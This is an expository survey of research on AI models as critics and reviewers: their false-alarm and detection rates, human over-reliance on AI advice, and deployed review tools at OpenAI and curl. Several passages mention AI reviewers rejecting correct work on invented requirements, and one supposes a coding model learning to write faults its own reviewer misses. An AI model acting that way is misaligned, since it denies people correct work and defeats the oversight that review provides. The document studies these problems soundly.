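Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured both kinds of error on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of designs. Both designs in a pair have the same specification, but one passes its simulation and the other fails. In 97 pairs, the faulty design is a real failure by a language model that was trying to write the circuit. A reviewer sees the specification and one of the two designs, can't run anything, and has to decide whether the design is correct. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

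| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Together, the 12 models rejected a correct design 325 times and missed a bug 59 times. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher detection rate than Claude Haiku 5.5, but if one design in ten had a bug, 86% of Haiku's flags would be right, compared with 16% of GPT-4.1's.

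Reviewers rejected correct designs for recurring reasons. Some misapplied the rules of Verilog, some invented requirements that weren't in the specification, and some objected to constructions that are legal in newer versions of the language.

Testing a reviewer on inserted bugs can overstate its accuracy. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with one small artificial change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easier to notice than a bug in code that a language model wrote to look right. The designs are at most 134 lines long, and the models' training data may have included correct versions of many of them, so the error rates could well be higher on new and larger designs.

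### When asking for reasons makes a reviewer worse

The wording of the request can change a reviewer's error rates as much as the choice of model. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict, for a verdict and an explanation, or for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the shares of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected on two of the three collections of tasks:

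| What the prompt asked for | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Verdict, explanation and correction | 73.2% | 87.9% |

On MBPP, the longest prompt reduced missed bugs from 19 to almost none but raised the number of correct programs rejected from 184 to 451. The effect was much weaker for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

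Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on requirements that the models had added themselves. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Mahmud found that asking models for reasons can improve their accuracy, but only if the reasons come before the verdict. When the verdict came first, Gemma 4 once declared a circuit design correct and then explained why it was buggy. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step after giving a verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Both changes together raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

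Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first in their prompts, so the explanation could not inform it. That accounts for the lack of improvement but not for the rise in false alarms. One possible cause of the rise is that, in the longest prompt, they asked for an explanation and a correction only if the answer was "no", which may have suggested that a fault was likely. They didn't test this separately.

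### Planted errors in scientific papers

A paper is harder to review than a short program, because its errors can be in the equations, the numbers, the references or the argument. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. For each paper, they made three altered copies and kept one unaltered copy. Each altered copy normally had four planted errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a claim about a cited paper, and one general error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. The 357 planted errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

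They compared 12 reviewing systems. The table gives the detection rates of three models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with detailed instructions:

| | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
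| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Skepthical, the team's own system, combines several models with computer algebra, code and a program that fetches the cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Fetching cited papers helped most in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. One other system could also fetch them but never did. Two smaller models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

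To study false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues looked at what the systems flagged in the unaltered copies. For most systems, less than 10% of these flags were clearly false, but the rate depended strongly on the subject. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general flags.

Part of this difference may come from how the team judged the flags. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, while a panel of three language models judged the general ones. Nobody checked either set of judgements by hand. The comparison is still a reason to check a mathematical objection before passing it on to an author, but 67% is a rough figure from 15 short papers.

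These percentages are shares of flags, not of sound papers, so they can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

### When the answer key is wrong

The unaltered papers could have had real errors, so the team judged each flag instead of counting them all as false. Many benchmarks use a fixed list of known flaws and count any other criticism as a false alarm.

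*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a critic that looks for limitations that a paper's authors haven't acknowledged. The benchmark's right answers are limitations raised in peer reviews and in later papers that criticise the work, an average of 4.6 per paper. Only 40.3% of the critic's claims matched one of these, but reviewers don't write down every weakness, so some of the other claims may be correct. Two people and two language models rated the validity of a sample of the claims at 4.3 out of 5 on average, which would be surprising if most of the unmatched claims were false.

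If a share $m$ of the claims match the list and a share $v$ of the rest are valid, the real precision is

$$m+(1-m)\,v.$$

If $m=0.403$ and half of the unmatched claims are valid, the true precision is 70%, so the benchmark's precision is a lower bound. To estimate $v$, the fraction of unmatched claims that are valid, somebody has to examine a sample of them without knowing which critic made each claim.

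Wrong labels can distort the detection rate too. Mahmud found six designs that the original benchmark counted as buggy because of quirks in the simulation, although their logic was correct. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the models appeared to miss. All 12 models also rejected one design that the benchmark counted as correct, and they were right to do so because, on inspection, the design and its specification did not match.

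### Ten reviewers and one test

Agreement among reviewers can also be misleading. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used large teams of AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported a *padding oracle*, a flaw that lets an attacker send altered messages and learn from the software's responses whether each one decrypts to the right format. With enough responses, the attacker can work out the original message.

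Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the finding, but according to the detailed account, more than 80 took part in the search and ten assigned to review the finding all confirmed it. Another agent, which hadn't seen the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key gave identical responses, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

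The reviewers had all assumed that a message in the right format would yield the real key. The original message does, but an attacker's altered message that happens to have the right format yields a wrong key. Decryption then fails at a later check, exactly as it does when the format is wrong.

If ten reviewers each endorsed a false finding 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all ten would endorse it about six times in a million. Reviewers that share an assumption don't make independent mistakes, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. Agarwal cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

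Unanimous rejection can be wrong for the same reason. In lcms2, a library for managing colours, the agents dismissed a real flaw because they thought an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to exploit it. An agent told to look for a smaller file found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, and the flaw is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. These are individual cases from one researcher's campaign, so they don't show how often unanimous agents are wrong.

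### Checking a critique before acting on it

The most convincing way to check a critique is to put it to a severe test. A critic that reports a bug in a program can often supply an input that should trigger it. Jin and Chen propose another test for a critic that rejects a program, which is to ask it for a corrected version and run both versions on the same test cases. If the original passes them all, the objection loses most of its support, though the tests may not cover the case it describes.

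The test itself can be faulty. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a program meant to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation instead. A useful precaution is to run the same test on a version without the suspected flaw, where it should find nothing.

Asking the same model the same question again adds little. Mahmud collected five answers per design from each of three models and used each model's majority answer. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the five answers were identical for 93% to 94% of designs.

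Using a different model as the reviewer may help more. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 competition mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and the solver could revise each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
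| None | | | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model reviewing its own work caught the most errors, but only 41 of its 59 rejections were justified, compared with 27 of 28 for gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company. In the 18 cases where self-review rejected a correct answer, the solver kept its answer 15 times and changed to a wrong one three times, so self-review would have done more harm if the solver had always followed it.

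Only the rise from 52% to 64% is statistically significant. The gap between 58% and 64% could be chance. With only one outside reviewer of this kind, it isn't clear whether the advantage came from being a different model or from being better at mathematics. Tanveer also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances, which lowers both of its error-finding rates.

A correct verdict also needs a correct reason, because an engineer will try to fix whatever the critique describes. Mahmud had two language models judge the reasons in all 1,309 cases where a reviewer correctly flagged a buggy design, with a third to settle disagreements. The reason named the real defect in 94% of cases. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and gave the right reason for only 41%. Two other models rejected a design with a faulty reset but blamed legal code and never mentioned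 the reset. Each judge gave higher marks to explanations from its own company's models.

Many criticisms of papers and explanations can't be settled by running a program, such as the criticism that an experiment was too narrow to support its conclusion. The critic can still quote the passage it objects to and say what evidence would answer the objection, but a person has to decide whether the objection is good.

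## Experiments on whether criticism improves human judgement

An accurate critique is useful only if it improves the reader's judgement. The evidence so far is mixed. Labellers found more hidden flaws when they had a model's critiques, but MMD-critic's criticisms did not reliably help people sort pictures, and most explanations did not lead people to reject a classifier with a planted flaw. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

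### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

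Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences to test whether the AI could still help. They divided participants into ten groups averaging 72 people and showed nine of the groups different parts of the AI's output.

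People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, a significant gain (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence gave no significant improvement over working alone. However, a Bonferroni correction for nine kinds of help would require a p-value below 0.0056, so the gain from search results and quotations could be due to chance.

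The overall figures combine two opposite effects. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means not using its help when it is right. When people saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not change significantly on the others (61.5% to 64.0%). When they saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong.

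If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and its help adds $g$ points to people's accuracy in those cases and takes away $l$ points in the rest, the overall change is

$$a\,g-(1-a)\,l.$$

When the AI is right 60.5% of the time ($a=0.605$), a 23-point loss in people's accuracy on the cases it gets wrong cancels a 15-point gain on the cases it gets right. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise people's overall accuracy by 13 points, even though they had become much worse at catching its mistakes. A rise in overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that people are checking the AI.

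Measuring over-reliance also requires a comparison with people who work alone. Many studies count how often people agree with a wrong AI. By that measure, the unassisted group would have an over-reliance rate of 38.5%, because that is how often they made the same mistakes as an AI whose output they had never seen. Jain and colleagues instead measure how much worse people do with the AI than without it.

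The benefit of the evidence did not last into a later round, when participants from the same pool had more practice and unassisted accuracy on the full collection had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were when working alone.

### Hearing both sides

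One of the ten groups saw a debate in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not. The evidence-only group did significantly better (p = 0.003). The debate neither helped when the AI's own verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored it. The debate contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

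Debate did better in other experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with final accuracy of 70.1% after a debate and 60.0% after consulting a single adviser.

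The 16-point rise in the newer experiment is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some could have improved just by answering again at random. The final scores correspond to 53 of 92 judges answering correctly after a debate and 39 of 80 after an adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adviser was also a weak comparison, because it argued for the false answer as often as the true one. Carro and colleagues did not compare debate with plain evidence, so their result does not contradict the fact-checking study.

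### When reviewers see an AI's findings

The company Anoki generates short video advertisements from online product listings, but the videos often misrepresent the product, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. AI judges flag possible faults, and human reviewers accept or reject each finding and add their own. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the same 60 advertisements with and without the AI findings visible. Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they saw the findings and 26% when they did not.

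The two groups differed in more than whether they had findings. The 58% comes from a panel of five reviewers, where a scene counted if more than half of those who reviewed that advertisement marked it. The 26% is the average of two reviewers who worked later, one of whom had also been on the panel. Reviewers with findings had to vote on every finding before submitting, and accepting one automatically copied it into their answers.

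One reviewer worked both with and without the findings, which gives a better comparison. This reviewer marked 57% of scenes when the findings were shown and 19% two weeks later, when they were hidden. Fatigue may explain part of the gap, since the reviewer's median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5 over the session without findings. But the gap was already large in the first 20 advertisements (61% against 25%), when the reviewer was still working slowly, so the findings almost certainly changed what this reviewer marked.

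The findings may have changed the reviewers' judgement for better or worse. If about 60% of the scenes were faulty, the findings helped reviewers notice faults they would otherwise have missed. If only 26% were faulty, more than half the marks made with the findings were wrong, and the reviewers were *anchoring*, or giving too much weight to what they saw first.

Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the extra marks are right, and the judge's error rates don't settle it. People labelled 120 scenes from other advertisements without seeing the judge's output, and found 29 faulty. The judge flagged 47% of these scenes, and 46% of its flags were right, which gives a detection rate of about 90% and a false alarm rate of about 33%. In the review itself, it flagged 70% of scenes. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of scenes were faulty, which favours the reviewers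 who saw the findings. But if its detection rate was the same and its false alarm rate was 60%, only about a third were faulty. It would help to have people who had not seen the findings carefully label the scenes in the review, or to add some invented findings and count how many the reviewers accept.

### Criticising explanations and their scores

Developers who have thousands of AI-written explanations to check often rely on automatic scores, which can also be wrong. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) built *ExCritique*, an interface for finding faults in both the explanations and the scores. It is designed for models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. The interface shows how three scores are distributed across all the explanations, lets the user select explanations with unusual combinations of scores, and displays the calculation behind each score.

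Sixteen people with machine learning experience, 12 of them PhD students, tested ExCritique. Each spent ten minutes with it and ten with a spreadsheet-style tool that had the same information but no interactive filters. They reported an average of 2.44 possible problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the other tool (p = 0.04). Nobody checked whether the problems were real, so ExCritique may have led people to find more real faults or to raise more false alarms. Participants rated ExCritique higher for understanding the explanations and the scores, but not for usability.

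In one inspected example, a model wrongly called the relationship between a cow and a sheep symbiotic, when the right answer was competitive. A score for covering the relevant concepts gave the explanation full marks because it mentioned a cow and a sheep. Another score measured how strongly the explanation supported the model's answer compared with the alternatives. The support was 0.915 for "symbiotic" and 0.995 for "competitive", which gave a score of 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479. Only the second score indicated that the explanation supported both answers. But that score hides the answer words before measuring support, which removes most of the evidence when the question is whether a shirt is black or white.

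### Trials of evaluative AI

Miller's evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In the first controlled comparison, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence for a price $h$ from a feature $x$, such as the age of the house, was

$$\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid\text{not }h)},$$

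which is positive if the feature supports that price and negative if it counts against it. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence, price hidden | Evidence on every price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
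| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Evidence on every price gave the best score, but Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, and over-reliance causes especially many errors when the AI is wrong that often. Compared with a recommendation, full evidence reduced agreement with the AI by about 21 percentage points when it was wrong, but increased disagreement by about 7 points when it was right. If those rates stayed the same, the recommendation would lead to fewer errors once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

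People also followed misleading evidence. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house favoured a medium price when the right answer was high, and everyone in the full-evidence group chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated whether each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evidence came from SHAP scores, and people in the evaluative AI group had to click buttons to see it. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. The differences among the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI did harm. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence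 in every round, a problem Miller had anticipated.

A third trial looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The analysis separates two quantities. If $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false alarm rate and $Z$ converts a rate to its position on a standard normal curve, then

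$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[Z(H)+Z(F)\bigr].$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well a person tells the two cases apart, and the criterion $c$ measures how much evidence the person demands. Someone with $d'=1$ and $c=0.5$ detects 50% of themes and raises false alarms in 16% of the other cases. If $c$ drops by 0.34 and $d'$ stays the same, the detection rate rises to 63% and the false alarm rate to 25%.

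Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. The criterion of people who explored the evidence without a recommendation was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. Knowledge of the task made people better at telling the cases apart but did not prevent the drop in criterion.

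Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse the wrong person. But people working alone were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower criterion could be an improvement where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. The difference between the two designs is uncertain, because drops of 0.09 and 0.19 are close when each has a standard error of 0.06.

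### Quotations from the case files

A study of legal review gives a clearer example of help. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can give the creditor a *default judgment*, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this task in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant lines from the files, which average about 55 pages. The software checks that every quotation appears in the files before showing it.

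The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them access to the assistant. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. These are the accuracy figures for four of the seven requirements:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
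| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The first three, which require searching many pages for a particular fact, showed the largest gains. For the debtor's address, the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Across 204 reviews, students alone caught 13 of 19 real defects and wrongly objected to about 25 sound cases, while students with the assistant caught 12 and wrongly objected to about nine.

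Students with the assistant were on average only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, so they could have gained most of their accuracy by following it. They caught most of its mistakes but also accepted some that unaided students avoided. The study had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed.

### Ease of checking, order and error rates

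The size of the gains in the legal study fits a pattern that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports from five earlier studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Reading a quoted line is much quicker than searching 55 pages. The advertising reviewers also rejected 153 of the 187 findings about mispronounced words, which they could check by replaying the narration. People had no such way to check the house-price evidence, because it was only the model's own estimate of what each feature implied.

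Access to evidence may not be enough to help people judge an AI's answer if they see the answer first. Recchia and colleagues gave participants answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, with 192 people, some read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

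One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but three ways of making people think first failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Deciding first can also cause under-reliance. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of the AI's advice, although the AI was more accurate. Even so, recording the first answer lets an organisation count how often the AI leads people to change a right answer to a wrong one.

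Another option is to separate the critique from the verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who criticises a paper should not also recommend whether to accept or reject it, and that someone else should check the judgement before it can influence the decision. The proposal has not been tested, but it resembles the fact-checking condition in which people saw the evidence and reached the verdict themselves.

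In the fact-checking study, showing people the AI's confidence scores did not prevent over-reliance. The scores were fairly accurate, yet people who saw them with the AI's verdicts did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues had more success using the scores to divide the work. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and took a majority vote of human raters otherwise. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the evidence.

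The evidence accounted for only part of that last gain, because many of the assisted raters had practised in earlier rounds. Practised raters without help later reached 90.3% under the same division of work. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

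## Criticism of models in actual use

The experiments on human judgement used questions whose answers the researchers knew. A hospital or software company that criticises a model in use has no answer key, so someone has to check each objection. Reports of such criticism therefore cover the time spent on these checks as well as the faults found.

### COVID-19 detectors and their shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained neural networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. X-rays are cheap, quick and widely available, but according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022), reading them for COVID-19 with few false alarms takes a radiologist with more than ten years' experience. A network that could do this as well would have been valuable, and several teams reported high accuracy.

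DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, doubted these results, partly because of where the training images came from. Because few X-rays of the new disease existed, developers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections, such as the lettering on the images, then predicts the label. This is an extreme form of the imbalance in the pneumonia study.

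When DeGrave and colleagues applied attribution methods to such networks, the scores pointed to confounding factors instead of signs of disease. This evidence was not conclusive on its own, since heatmaps in the controlled tests sometimes highlighted a tag that the network ignored. But if the networks had learned to recognise the source of an image, they should do worse at hospitals where the same differences are not correlated with the disease. They did fail on images from new hospitals.

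A drop in accuracy can have other causes, such as different machines or milder cases. The attributions make it less likely that these explain the whole drop, which is in turn some evidence that the attributions were not misleading. Showing that one particular marking caused the errors would require altering it and running the network again.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. A shortcut may be present at every hospital, like the chest drains described earlier.

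The later paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examines the data, using networks called "detectives" that each detect one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. The researchers first check that a detective works, then measure how well it separates the COVID-19 images in a data set from the others. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 means that the property predicts the label, so a classifier could exploit it. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

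This test can identify a bad data set before anyone trains a classifier on it. It doesn't show that a given classifier uses the shortcut, and a clean result covers only the properties for which somebody has built a detective.

AutoQC, described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), also checks data for problems before training. The paper cites a systematic review, carried out a year after the pandemic began, that found a lack of clinically viable models for reading medical images. The paper gives shortcut learning as a major reason and adds that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. AutoQC sorts large collections of X-rays, gives developers statistics about them, and suggests a subset for people to inspect. Developers can then balance the groups or train the model not to use the feature in question. They can use AutoQC without first finding a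 suspicious heatmap, but a person still has to judge whether an oddity in the images matters for the diagnosis.

### A code reviewer with few false alarms

At OpenAI, a language model reviews every change that engineers propose to the company's code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain how they trained it and what they learned from using it. They worried that coding models already produce more code than people can check carefully, and that some of it may contain severe bugs, accidental or deliberate.

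Most earlier reviewing systems were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. This is fast, but the system can miss how a change affects the rest of the program. Suppose an engineer makes a function return a time in seconds instead of milliseconds. The new lines look fine, but code in another file that still treats the value as milliseconds now waits a thousandth as long as it should. Missing context can also cause false alarms, as when a system flags a function for not checking for empty input that code in another file has already checked for.

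OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in a project's code repository and run programs. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, whereas changing a threshold can't achieve both. Training the model to review code improved the results further. People judged the comments, which were on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

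The team still had to decide how sure the reviewer should be before commenting. They wanted comments with a high value of

$$P\,S-V-(1-P)\,F,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost it saves if it is, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making if this is positive, which means

$$P>\frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste 8 minutes, the chance must be above 83%. A comment about a spelling mistake that wastes one minute isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct but trivial remarks on style.

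OpenAI accepted a modest loss in detection to keep its code reviewer's false alarms low, because engineers bypass a slow or noisy tool however well it scores on benchmarks. Teams can give the reviewer written instructions to report anything from only the most certain and serious faults to as many as possible. OpenAI treats the automatic checks used in training coding models as a separate task, where coverage matters more than avoiding false alarms because no engineer has to read them.

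Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which shows that the comments affect the code. This figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because an engineer may leave a real but minor fault alone or make a needless change to resolve a comment. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer has also caught problems serious enough to block a launch.

The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it might learn to write faults that its own review misses. As a rough check, the team compared the reviewer's comments on code written by people with those on code written entirely by the model. The reviewer commented on 36% of the model's changes, and 46% of those comments led to a correction, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The team regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. However, a missed fault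 produces no comment, so these percentages could stay the same even if the reviewer missed more faults. The team acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this.

They also tested the reviewer on serious faults that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation the coding model had used. With less computation, though, its performance fell faster on the coding model's code than on code written by people. The faults in this test came from the comments of an earlier reviewing model, so the test can't measure how well the new reviewer finds faults the earlier one missed.

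Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a bug, and engineers who read the code carefully find half of the bugs that reach them. Without an automatic reviewer, 50 bugs get through. A reviewer that catches 60% leaves 40 for the engineers, who miss 20. If the engineers stop reading, all 40 get through, and most of the benefit is lost. If they stop reading and the reviewer catches only 40%, 60 get through, more than with no automatic reviewer.

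The team report that fewer changes now need later bug fixes, which suggests that this hasn't happened at OpenAI. They give no figures, and better coding models could have had the same effect.

### Why curl stopped paying for reports

OpenAI's calculation accounts for the time a reader must spend, but people who submit security reports for a reward have little reason to consider it. The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid for such reports from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. In that time, it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the scheme and paid more than $100,000 in rewards.

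curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, writes that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The developers had been reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw, and now had to read more than 20. Some false reports took a long time to disprove. At a precision of 5%, reading reports pays off only if a real flaw is worth at least 20 times the cost of checking one report. That may well be true for software as widely used as curl, but the developers have only so many hours.

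Stenberg blames the fall in precision on a flood of worthless AI-written reports and on worse reports from people. He presumes that AI had misled some of these people, though this wasn't obvious. He describes reporters who argued at length that a finding was critical but never offered to fix it. The fall doesn't measure the accuracy of AI critics, because nobody knows how many of the reports came from AI. Stenberg also suggests that researchers may have found the easier flaws in the first five years, which would have lowered the confirmation rate anyway.

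Ending the rewards was meant to remove the incentive to invent flaws, but the evidence that money caused the problem is mixed. HackerOne, the company that ran the scheme, compared curl with other open-source projects that pay for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Those projects received about the same number of reports as before or slightly fewer, while curl's number rose sharply. Rewards alone therefore can't explain the increase, and Stenberg says it is still unclear why curl suffered more.

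The developers also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and kept their policy of banning and publicly ridiculing people who submit AI-written junk. They decided against charging for each report, partly because a fee would deter some people with real findings. Ending the rewards could deter some of them too, although Stenberg expects the best reporters to keep reporting.

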